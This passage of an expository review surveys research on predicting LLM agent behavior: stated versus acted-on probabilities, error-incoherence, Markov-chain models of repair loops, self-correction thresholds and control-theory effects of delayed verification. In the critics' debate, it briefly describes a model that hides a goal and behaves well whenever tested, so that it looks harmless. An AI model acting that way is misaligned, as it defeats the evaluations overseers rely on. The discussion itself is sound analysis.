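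Yamin and colleagues assumed nothing about the model's utilities. A cautious doctor and a bold one may act differently on the same 30% risk, and both can be rational. But a rational agent's choice can depend on the patient's true condition only through the agent's belief about it. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom turn out to be ill. If it diagnoses illness in 20 of the 30 ill patients and 10 of the 70 healthy ones, its choices contain information that the stated 30% leaves out, so 30% can't have been the belief that guided them. Yamin and colleagues prove that no utility function can reconcile such choices with the stated belief, even if the agent's choices include random noise or it overweights small probabilities.

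All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed the test. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted each model's choice from its stated probability, then checked how much adding the patient's true condition improved the prediction. The improvement ranged from 0% to 23%. When the prediction also used the facts in the patient's description, adding the true condition still helped in 12 of the 16 cases, but by less than 3% in five of those.

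Other checks separated the models more clearly. A rational agent should become more ready to diagnose an illness as the stated probability of illness rises. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort passed this check in every setting. Llama 4 Scout failed half of the comparisons between diagnosing diabetes and ruling it out, and most other failures involved the option to defer. Telling a model how its estimate would be scored should not change the estimate, but it typically moved Llama's estimate by about 0.22, more than twice the ordinary variation between repeated answers. The shift for GPT-5 with high effort was about 0.07, no more than its ordinary variation.

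Yamin and colleagues conclude that the departures from rationality are often mild and that stated probabilities can still be useful if someone checks them for the particular model and task. A failed test shows that the probabilities a model states are not the beliefs it acts on, but it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs or utilities. A designer who lets an agent deploy a patch only when it states at least 90% confidence is assuming that the agent's stated probabilities match the beliefs it acts on.

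### Whether preferred outcomes change behavior

If a model's fitted utilities are goals, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven bare models. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with countries, animal species, religions and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices, reproducing the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found.

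They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports or translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged the two texts without knowing which was which.

The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman's other experiments show that the judges could detect better work. Text written after a plea to try hard won 76.8% of the time, and text written after calling the model "world-class" rather than "skilled" won 61.2%. Promising money for something harmful made the writing worse than a prompt with no sponsor, so the models didn't simply ignore what the prize would pay for.

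This is strong evidence against reading a model's answers to forced choices as a list of things it strives for. The evidence is limited, though, because the models could bring about the outcome only by writing a better text. A model in a loop may be able to act on a preference more directly, such as by choosing which file to edit or which supplier to order from. The open questions in *Utility Engineering*, where the fitted utilities predicted many answers, are closer to that situation.

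### Measuring how failures vary

A maximizer with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models fail this way and how far their failures vary from run to run. They held the model fixed, ran it repeatedly on the same task, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the spread of the individual results around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of tasks:

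error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means that all the error comes from repeating the same mistake, and a value of 1 means that the average result is correct and all the error comes from variation around it. The measure involves no preferences or axioms, so it differs from coherence in decision theory despite the similar name.

Suppose the repair agent attempts the 29 February bug many times, and 60% of its attempts pass a hidden test. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the correct score is 1 and the average is 0.6, so the bias is 0.4. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the total error is the squared bias plus the variance, 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6, which equals the success rate.

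If the agent passes with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the error is 1 − *p*, so the variance divided by the error is *p*.

| Success rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

On a single pass/fail test, a better agent always has higher error-incoherence. Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate, also rises with the success rate above 50%, from 0.04 at 60% to 0.64 at 90%. A more reliable agent can therefore score as both more consistent and more incoherent, because outcome consistency describes all the runs and error-incoherence describes only the error.

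With several tests, error-incoherence is the average of the agent's success rates, weighted by its failure rate on each test. A test it always passes therefore has no effect. If the agent never passes one test and passes another half the time, the total variance is 0.25 and the total error is 1.5, so error-incoherence is about 0.17.

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. They tested bare models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on questions about safety-related behavior, such as whether the model reports an instinct to survive. For the multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, so the shortcut for pass/fail tests doesn't apply there. On SWE-bench, the models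 worked in a loop with tools, and the researchers scored each attempt by which of the task's unit tests it passed. These coding runs are the study's direct evidence about composite agents.

### Longer runs and larger models

On every task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. The rise means that more of the failures were on tests that the agent passed in other attempts. By the shortcut for pass/fail tests, error-incoherence would have fallen if the agent had merely come closer to failing every test every time.

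Harder tasks also have longer runs, so Hägele and colleagues made a second comparison, in which they split the runs on each question at their median length. The longer runs again had higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although the two groups were about equally successful.

The results on model size were less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors overall.

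They also trained small models from scratch to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. In this setting, at least, the models learned the right target before they learned to move toward it reliably. In a separate survey, one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The survey deserves the least weight because it records impressions rather than behavior.

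Averaging several o4-mini answers to each GPQA question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. A harness can similarly combine several attempts at a coding task, because each attempt can start from a fresh copy of the repository. An agent can't start over this way after it has sent an email or deleted a customer's records. A larger reasoning budget also helped slightly in most models, but the benefit was much smaller than the harm from naturally long runs.

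### The dispute over the findings

Critics first objected to the study's original name for its measure, "incoherence". A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an incoherence of 0. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 scores 0.999, although it almost never errs. A poker player who varies bluffs at random, as good play requires, would also count as incoherent. Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word was confusing and renamed the measure "error-incoherence". They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, particularly for systems far more capable than today's. They revised the accompanying blog post to make clear that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur.

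Some critics were unconvinced by the comparison of long and short runs on the same question. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make almost any answer look plausible. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whatever the model. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the claim that models lose direction over longer runs. The cause may not matter much for predicting failures, since a long run is a warning sign either way, but it matters a great deal for preventing them by shortening runs.

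Critics argued that the headline was misleading because error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. The researchers replied that the answer depends on how the experiments are weighted, and their revised post describes the relationship between model size and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". It calls the effect of length their most robust finding.

The hardest disagreement is about far more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time, and that few such systems act as optimizers of a fixed goal. Critics replied that few dynamical systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Hägele and colleagues agreed that every useful property takes work to produce, and said this was their point. Developers train models to make fewer errors, but that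 training doesn't favor one kind of remaining error over another.

Critics also distinguished models that fail because they lack ability from models that fail because they pursue another goal. A small model that picks the wrong answer every time has high bias, but it isn't scheming. Conversely, a model that hides a goal and behaves well whenever someone tests it would show only its random mistakes, so it would score as error-incoherent and harmless. The authors replied that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody intended. That is true of its behavior as a whole, but a test can only measure the behavior it elicits. They also argued that trends measured on small models have often continued in much larger ones, and said they trust such measurements more than thought experiments.

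Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that is at least as important as the critics' objections. They divide bias into failure to learn the training goal and error in the goal itself. They believe their tasks contained no meaningful error of the second kind, since a unit test or a correct answer is a clear target. If developers train a capable model on a badly chosen goal, Hägele and colleagues expect that error to dominate as other sources of error shrink. Their results therefore give some reason to expect accidents rather than a single hidden aim, but only where the training goal was sound. They did the research in summer 2025, so the numbers are for models of that time.

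### Long tasks as evidence of pursuit

Some critics found it odd to call models increasingly incoherent while developers compete to have them finish ever longer tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with a "time horizon". This is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. To finish a task that takes a person a working day, an agent has to direct hundreds of steps at one result and recover from its own mistakes. Someone who treats the agent as pursuing a goal would predict this behavior, which is that of a model run in a loop.

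The harness may keep supplying the goal, as Codex does with the user's request, so a long horizon does not show that the model itself holds the goal throughout. A long horizon is also compatible with high error-incoherence, because completing more tasks reduces the total error, while error-incoherence measures how the remaining error is divided.

In the earlier example of two systems that both repair half of ten bugs, the one that always repairs the same five has an error-incoherence of 0, and the one that repairs each bug in half of its runs has a score of 0.5. Rerunning a system on a bug it failed to repair therefore helps only with the second, which has an even chance of fixing it.

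## What can a step-by-step process model predict?

An observer can predict whether a rerun will fix a bug that the system failed to fix using only the system's success rate on that bug, without assuming anything about what the system wants. A process model applies the same approach within a run. From the measured probabilities of moving between the run's states, an observer can calculate how often the system will succeed, how it will fail and how long it will take.

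### Compounding error

The simplest process model is a series of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, that gives about 82% over 10 steps and 36% over 50. At 99% per step, the 50-step figure rises to 61%, so small improvements per step can greatly increase the success rate of long runs.

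Real agents at first seemed to follow this pattern. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explained METR's results by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life. If it is one hour, the agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

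A constant failure rate also implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that it is 4 to 6 times shorter. This suggests that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Researchers have since fitted the curve S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where S(*t*) is the success rate on tasks of length *t*, *s* sets the scale, and a κ below 1 means the failure rate falls. A ratio of 4 to 6 corresponds to a κ between about 0.8 and 0.6. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later fits gave a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and Ord no longer assumes a constant rate.

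But the failure rate may not be falling within any task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half have a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the average risk at the next step is only 2.2%, although the risk has not changed on any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a curve drawn across different tasks can't distinguish a falling risk within tasks from a change in the mix of surviving tasks, but repeated runs on the same task can.

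The formula *p*ⁿ also assumes that any wrong step makes the whole run fail. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that selects the address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. The agent recognizes the mistake at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens the airline's site and resumes the search. A model of such a run needs to include recovery from errors.

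### The repair system as a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A state is absorbing if a run that enters it never leaves. The repair system has two absorbing states, a correct fix and an accepted wrong fix.

Suppose the coder's patch passes the tests in half of all rounds, and the coder tries again when it fails. Of the patches that pass, 60% are correct and the reviewer approves them, 10% are wrong but the reviewer approves them anyway, and the reviewer sends back the other 30% with objections. Each round then ends in a correct fix with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and in an accepted wrong fix with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability of another round is the remaining 0.65.

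The probability that a run ever ends correctly is a sum over all the rounds in which it could do so:

0.30 + 0.65 × 0.30 + 0.65² × 0.30 + … = 0.30 / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.86

The other 14% of runs end in an accepted wrong fix. A run takes 1 / 0.35 ≈ 2.9 rounds on average, and about 1 in 5,000 would reach the 20-round limit.

Larger systems need the same sum in matrix form, a method that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) takes from classical software reliability. The matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and the vector R holds the probability of moving from each of them straight to success. The matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each state, and NR gives the probability of eventual success from each state. In the repair system, an average run visits testing 2.9 times and review 1.43 times. Each review has a 60% chance of ending the run correctly,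 so the probability of success is 1.43 × 0.6 = 0.86, matching the earlier result.

The chain can also forecast the effect of an intervention. Suppose a stricter reviewer approves half as many wrong patches but also rejects some correct ones, so the 60% and 10% become 50% and 5%. Or suppose the developer keeps the old reviewer and cuts the limit to three rounds.

| Version | Correct fix | Accepted wrong fix | No approval within the limit | Average rounds |
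|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 rounds | 86% | 14% | 0.02% | 2.9 |
| Stricter reviewer, 20 rounds | 91% | 9% | 0.2% | 3.6 |
| Original reviewer, 3 rounds | 62% | 10% | 27% | 2.1 |

Lowering the limit doesn't change the quality of the approved patches, because in every round six correct patches are approved for every wrong one. A patch approved in round 15 should therefore be as likely to be correct as one approved in round 1, and successful and failed runs should be equally long.

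Evidence from real coding agents contradicts this. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed trajectories were longer on average than successful ones and varied more in length. Some may have run into a limit, but the more likely reason is that bugs differ in difficulty and a long run is a sign of a hard one. A chain with one set of probabilities for all bugs would then overestimate the chance of approval late in a run. Separate chains for easy and hard bugs would help, if someone can tell beforehand which bugs are hard.

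### Estimating the chain from trajectories

Trajectories record tool calls and text, not states, so somebody has to decide which steps count as the same state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a procedure called TraceToChain that does this automatically. It turns each step into a list of features, such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code, and groups similar steps into states. Then it counts. If *m* is the number of unfinished states, the estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is:

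(moves from *i* to *j* + 1) / (all moves from *i* + *m* + 2)

In the repair system, *m* is 2. If 60 of 100 reviews ended in a correct approval, the estimated probability of that outcome is 61/104, or about 59%. Because of the added 1, a move that never appears in the logs gets a probability of about 1% instead of zero.

TraceToChain then tests the chain in two ways. The first test compares the predicted number of steps to success with the observed number. The second checks whether using the previous state as well as the current one would improve the predictions enough to justify a more complex model. The second test matters because the step counts can match even when the chain's main assumption, that the next step depends only on the current state, is false. On simulated data in which the next step depended on the last two states, the first test never rejected the simple chain, while the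 second always did.

Markov chains generated the runs for seven simulated agent frameworks. A chain estimated from 200 runs predicted the success rate of 200 other runs within about 5 percentage points at every step limit. This shows that the procedure can recover a Markov chain when one exists, but it is not evidence that real agents behave like Markov chains.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) sorts each step in logs of agent runs into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. From 2,375 transitions in 285 runs, it estimates that an agent at the safe level has a 54% chance of staying there at the next step, which implies that only about 5% of runs would stay there for five steps. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of moving directly to a violation at the next step. The paper assumes that the next level depends only on the current one. It defends this by arguing that access to sensitive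 data and powerful tools only grows during a run, so the current level reflects much of the history.

Process mining, which companies use to reconstruct their procedures from event logs, can find a process model's states and the paths between them. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) applies it to agents by treating model calls with the same system prompt as one node and drawing an edge wherever one call follows another. The resulting graph shows the workflow the system followed, which may differ from the one its developer designed.

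A program called a probabilistic model checker can test a chain against a rule. For the repair system, the rule might be that the user receives an accepted wrong fix in fewer than 10% of runs. The original version breaks this rule, but the version with the stricter reviewer meets it. Researchers have done little of this testing for language-model agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists only one study that treats safety in terms of probabilities, and none that checks an agent's plans against rules in PCTL, the standard logic for rules about probabilities.

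*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) checks language models against PCTL rules, but only models whose choice depends on the current state alone. The repair system's coder doesn't qualify because it reads the feedback from earlier rounds. A modeler could include that feedback in the state, but then nearly every state would be new and the logs would contain too few visits to each one to estimate anything.

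### When another round of correction helps

A language model can also review its own answer with no outside check. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, model this with two states, correct and incorrect. Let *a* be the accuracy before a round, *c* the probability that the round corrects a wrong answer, and *e* the probability that it introduces an error into a correct one. The accuracy afterwards is:

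*a*′ = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The change in accuracy is (1 − *a*)*c* − *ae*, which is positive only if:

*c* / *e* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

Suppose a model is 70% accurate and, in each round of self-correction, corrects 20% of its wrong answers (*c* = 0.2) and spoils 10% of its correct ones (*e* = 0.1). One round lowers its accuracy to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, because *c*/*e* is 2 and would have to exceed 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 for accuracy to rise. With the same rates, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 55%. If the rounds continue, both models approach *c*/(*c* + *e*), about 67%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) derives a formula of the same form, in which accuracy moves toward a fixed limit and the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor each round. Here the factor is 1 − *c* − *e* = 0.7.

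The threshold rises steeply with accuracy. At 90% accuracy, a model has to correct errors at nine times the rate at which it introduces them, and at 95%, 19 times. This explains why a model that is already good at a task can lose accuracy by checking its work.

Liu and Meng tested seven models on three sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. Self-correction avoided lowering accuracy only in models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while the others, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it cut the rate of new errors from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. This is good evidence that the new errors caused the loss. The gain was small because the prompt prevented new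 errors without making the model better at finding its existing mistakes. Liu and Meng think that improving this ability would probably take further training.

Most repair loops check an answer and change it only if it fails. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Its rule is to repair an answer only while the answer's estimated probability of being correct is below *c*/(*c* + *e*), which is Liu and Meng's condition rearranged.

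In the example above, that limit is 67%. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. An approved answer is then correct with probability 0.63/0.72 = 87.5%, so the system should keep it. A rejected answer is correct with probability 0.07/0.28 = 25%, so the system should repair it. Repairing only the rejected answers raises accuracy from 70% to 73.5%, while repairing every answer lowers it to 69%.

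Wu and colleagues tested their rule with small open models. In a setting made deliberately difficult with a mismatched prompt, a model solved 70.0% of school mathematics problems without repair and 11.6% after five compulsory rounds of repair. Their rule reached 72.2%. Its gain over no repair could be chance, so its benefit there was avoiding the damage from compulsory repair. In a favorable setting, five compulsory rounds raised the score from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the rule reached only 84.5% because it stopped some useful repairs.

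The rule also depends on a checker that can tell correct answers from wrong ones. With a checker that accepted both at almost the same rate, the rule's score fell to 22.3%, compared with 80.3% with no repair. A simpler policy, which kept the old answer unless the new one won at least five more of the checker's eight votes, scored 79.3%.

### Stopping is easier than choosing the best round

Deciding when to stop is a separate problem from deciding which version to deliver. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, studied a loop in which a writer drafts an answer and a critic comments on it, for up to six rounds. One policy compared numerical representations of the drafts and stopped the loop once their meaning had barely changed for two rounds in a row. On 60 questions, it used 38% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than running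 all six rounds, with no detectable change in quality.

Quality did not depend much on the number of rounds. The first draft scored slightly higher than the sixth, and a policy that had a judge score every draft used more than twice as many tokens without improving quality. But for most questions, one round seemed clearly better than the rest. A hypothetical policy that always delivered the highest-scoring draft would have raised quality by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the change in meaning nor the change in score identified that draft during the run.

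The gap is probably smaller than 0.115, because the same noisy judge picked the best draft and scored it, so some drafts won by luck. The study also used a small model and questions with short answers, which may leave little for revision to improve.

Choosing which version to deliver is easy when a reliable score exists. The research system in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) scores every round on the task's metric, keeps the best version so far as its "Champion" and delivers it at the end. After each round, a model call decides whether to stop and, if not, what to try next. The repair system has no such score, and when it reaches its limit it delivers the latest version, which may be worse than an earlier one. Keeping the version that passed the most tests would be a simple improvement if the tests stayed the same from round to round, but they may not, because the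 tester can rewrite them.

### Analyzing the program instead of the runs

Some predictions follow from the code, so they need no trajectories. Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, propose analyzing agents the way computer scientists analyze algorithms, by counting basic operations and working out how the count grows with task size. Their basic operation is a single execution of the model, which produces one token. They offer this as an alternative to reasoning about agents as if they were people. The earlier *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) represents a program as a graph of model calls and other operations, and measures both error and resource use at each node.

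Suppose each round of the repair system adds 2,000 tokens of feedback that the coder has to reread in every later round. The coder then reads 420,000 tokens over 20 rounds and 1.64 million over 40, nearly four times as many. If the planner can split a 40-round job into four independent 10-round jobs, the total falls to 440,000. This calculation doesn't require measuring the model's success rate, but it doesn't show whether the four parts will fit together.

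Combining this count with the Markov chain gives a forecast of how many tokens the coder will read. In a run of the average length, 2.9 rounds, the coder would read about 11,000 tokens. The average over all runs is about 16,300, because the coder reads far more tokens in the few long runs than in the short ones.

Code analysis can also find loops that may never end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, which analyzes an agent's source code without running it. It maps how model calls, tools and stored state feed into one another, looks for cycles that repeat a costly operation or keep adding to the state, and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

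A tool scanned 6,549 public agent projects and reported 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. The most common kinds were uncapped retries, uncapped tool calls and conversations between agents with no limit on turns. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty model output by adding a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, with no limit on how often. The 68 cases are a minimum, because the review covered only the loops the tool reported.

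A limit on one loop doesn't limit the loops inside it. The repair system's 20-round cap guarantees that a run will end, provided that each round ends. If the tester rewrote its tests until they ran without a syntax error, with no cap on the rewrites, a run could stay in round 1 indefinitely. IAL-Scan is designed to catch this kind of mistake. It can't catch a loop that has a proper limit but makes no progress, such as 20 rounds of the same useless edit.

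### Correlated errors, missing states and changed settings

Multiplying probabilities is valid only when the events are independent. Two systems described earlier each repair half of ten bugs. The one whose results vary from run to run has an 87.5% chance of repairing a given bug at least once in three attempts, while the one that always repairs the same five stays at 50% on average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that when attempts share a hidden condition that affects success, such as task difficulty, at least one is less likely to succeed, and all are more likely to succeed, than if they were independent. Comparing how often all attempts at a task succeed with the rate predicted for independent attempts therefore reveals the correlation.

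The same problem affects checks. If the tester misses 10% of wrong patches and the reviewer independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same patches, 10% do. Independence is doubtful when every component calls the same base model, as in AgentForge. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites evidence that models correct an error when the prompt attributes it to a user or a tool, but fail to correct the same error in their own output. Presenting the patch to the reviewer as someone else's work may avoid this blind spot, but it won't help if the coder and the reviewer both misunderstand leap years in the same way.

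A chain also can't predict an outcome that its states leave out. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models a loop between a language model and a formal verifier, with "Verified" as the end state, so every run in the model eventually succeeds. That may be reasonable when the verifier checks a mathematical proof. If a model of the repair system likewise left out the reviewer's approval of wrong fixes and counted those rounds as repeats, it would predict that every run ends correctly, after 3.3 rounds on average.

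Adding 1 to every count gives some probability to unobserved moves between known states, but none to unknown states. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) notes that methods for tracking changes in business processes assume a largely fixed set of activities, while an agent's tools and roles can change during deployment. If the repair system gains a tool for installing software packages, the old trajectories contain no information about how often it will install a harmful one.

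Even when the states are known, the probabilities apply only to the setting in which they were measured. Wu and colleagues found that the probability of correctness above which further repair does harm ranged from 29% to 95% across settings. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct should therefore get another round of repair in the setting with the 95% threshold, but not in the one with the 29% threshold. In another of their experiments, two rounds of repair raised accuracy from 45% to 87%. They then introduced a mismatched prompt in round 3, and accuracy fell to 12% by round 6. A chain fitted to the first two rounds could not have predicted this drop.

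One precaution is to estimate the chain separately for each setting. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) calculates transition rates for agents in each of ten simulated worlds to see how much the rates vary. It ignores states with fewer than 20 visits and repeats the analysis with other language models. This helps with settings that someone has already observed, but nobody has observed the coder working with the stricter reviewer. The forecast for that setting holds only if the coder keeps writing the same patches after it starts receiving more objections.

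## What does control theory predict about agent loops?

If the coder responds to a stricter reviewer by writing different patches, those patches will draw different objections. Output that returns to a system as input is called feedback. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with feedback, predicts whether a loop will settle, swing back and forth or go further and further wrong. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems.

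### The parts of a control loop

The *state* of a system is the set of facts that, together with any outside input, determines what can happen next. In the repair system, these are the code, the tests and the feedback so far. The *target* is the condition the loop should reach, here that all tests pass and the reviewer approves. A *sensor* measures the state, and here the test run and the reviewer together do this. A *controller* turns the *error*, the gap between the sensor's reading and the target, into a correction. The harness and the coder together act as the controller. The harness decides whether another round starts and what feedback the coder sees, and the coder edits the code.

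A loop is *stable* if the error shrinks again after something pushes the system off target. *Gain* is how strongly the system corrects an observed error, and *delay* is how late the correction comes. The repair system has no delay in this sense, because each round waits for its test results. A developer could introduce a delay by moving a slow test suite into the background to save time. The coder would then keep editing while receiving test results for a version from two rounds earlier.

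### What delay does to a correction

Test results and reviews are hard to express as one number, so a simpler task shows the effect of delay more clearly. Suppose the coder has to tune how many seconds the shop's server waits for a payment service before it gives up. Let *x*(*t*) be the error of this setting in round *t*, positive if the wait is too long and negative if it is too short. In each round, the coder changes the setting by a fraction *k* of the error that a load test measured *d* rounds ago:

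*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Here *k* is the gain and *d* is the delay. With no delay, each round multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the error shrinks as long as *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the coder overshoots every round, but by less each time.

With a delay, substituting *x*(*t*) = *z*ᵗ into the rule gives *z*^(*d*+1) − *z*^*d* + *k* = 0, and the error dies out only if every solution *z*, including the complex ones, has a size below 1. For a delay of one round, the equation is *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. Its two solutions multiply to *k*, and once *k* exceeds 1/4 they are a complex pair of equal size, √*k*, so the loop is stable up to *k* = 1. For any delay *d*, the limit on *k* is 2cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)), which is about 0.618 for two rounds and 0.24 for six.

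The table shows how an initial error of one second changes with a gain of 0.8. This gain is below the limit for delays of zero and one but above it for a delay of two.

| Round | No delay | One round late | Two rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.56 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.38 | 2.15 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −3.20 |

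In the last column, the error falls to 0.2 in round 3. But the coder is still receiving the measurements from rounds 1 and 2, which show an error of 1, so it subtracts 0.8 twice more. By the time the load test shows the overshoot, the wait is far too short. The coder then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings grow by about 8% per round.

Halving the gain to 0.4 makes the loop stable again, and the swings shrink by about 12% per round. Keeping the gain at 0.8 works better if the harness lets the coder change the setting only after the result for the current version arrives. The coder then acts every third round and removes 80% of the error each time.

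A stable loop can still settle on the wrong result. If the load test always reads one second too high, the rule without delay becomes *x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*(*x*(*t*) + 1), which settles at an error of −1 for any stable gain. A test suite that misses the leap-year case has a similar effect on the repair system, because further rounds bring the code closer to passing the tests but no closer to fixing the bug.

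### Late verification in groups of models

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) applies this mathematics to a group of agents that debate a claim while verifiers check it. Earlier models, including Liu and Meng's threshold for self-correction, have no delay. The paper represents each agent's belief as one number and its error as that number's distance from the truth. In every round, an agent moves toward its neighbors' beliefs and receives a correction based on its error some rounds earlier. Faulty agents hold a fixed wrong belief and pull their neighbors toward it, while "correctors", agents with verified evidence, always hold the true value.

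The paper proves that the group's error splits into separate patterns, each of which follows a rule like the coder's:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*) + *g*

Here *a* is the share of the error that survives a round of debate, and *g* is the constant pull of the faulty agents. If debate alone never reduces the error, *a* is 1 and the limits on *k* are the same as before. If debate halves the error each round, the limit for a delay of two rises from 0.618 to 0.78. The error pattern that debate corrects most slowly sets the limit for the whole group. When messages between the agents are as late as the verifiers' corrections, the limit applies to the combined strength of both. The paper identifies this as the least stable arrangement.

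A stable group settles at an error of *g* / (1 − *a* + *k*), whatever the delay. Stronger verification therefore reduces the lasting damage from faulty agents but brings the group closer to oscillation, so more checking is not always better.

A simulation without language models tested the formula on a corrector whose response levels off for large errors. With delays of one, two and three rounds, sustained swings began at a correction strength within 2% of the predicted value.

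The paper then had language models estimate eight quantities with known values while a corrector told them to remove half of their error. This gain of 0.5 is below the limit for a delay of one round but above the limit of 0.24 for a delay of six. Across five open models, the estimates swung past the true value in 96–100% of runs with the long delay and in 0–4% with the short one. This is limited evidence for the theory, because there were only eight questions and the agents mostly followed the corrector, which made the setup close to a simulation of the equation. The size of the swings is more informative. The equation predicted that errors would grow to 17 times the scale of the quantity, but the actual errors stayed below about 1 times that scale. The theory therefore correctly predicted when swings would appear, but not how large they would get. Agents that relied more on their own judgment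 damped the swings.

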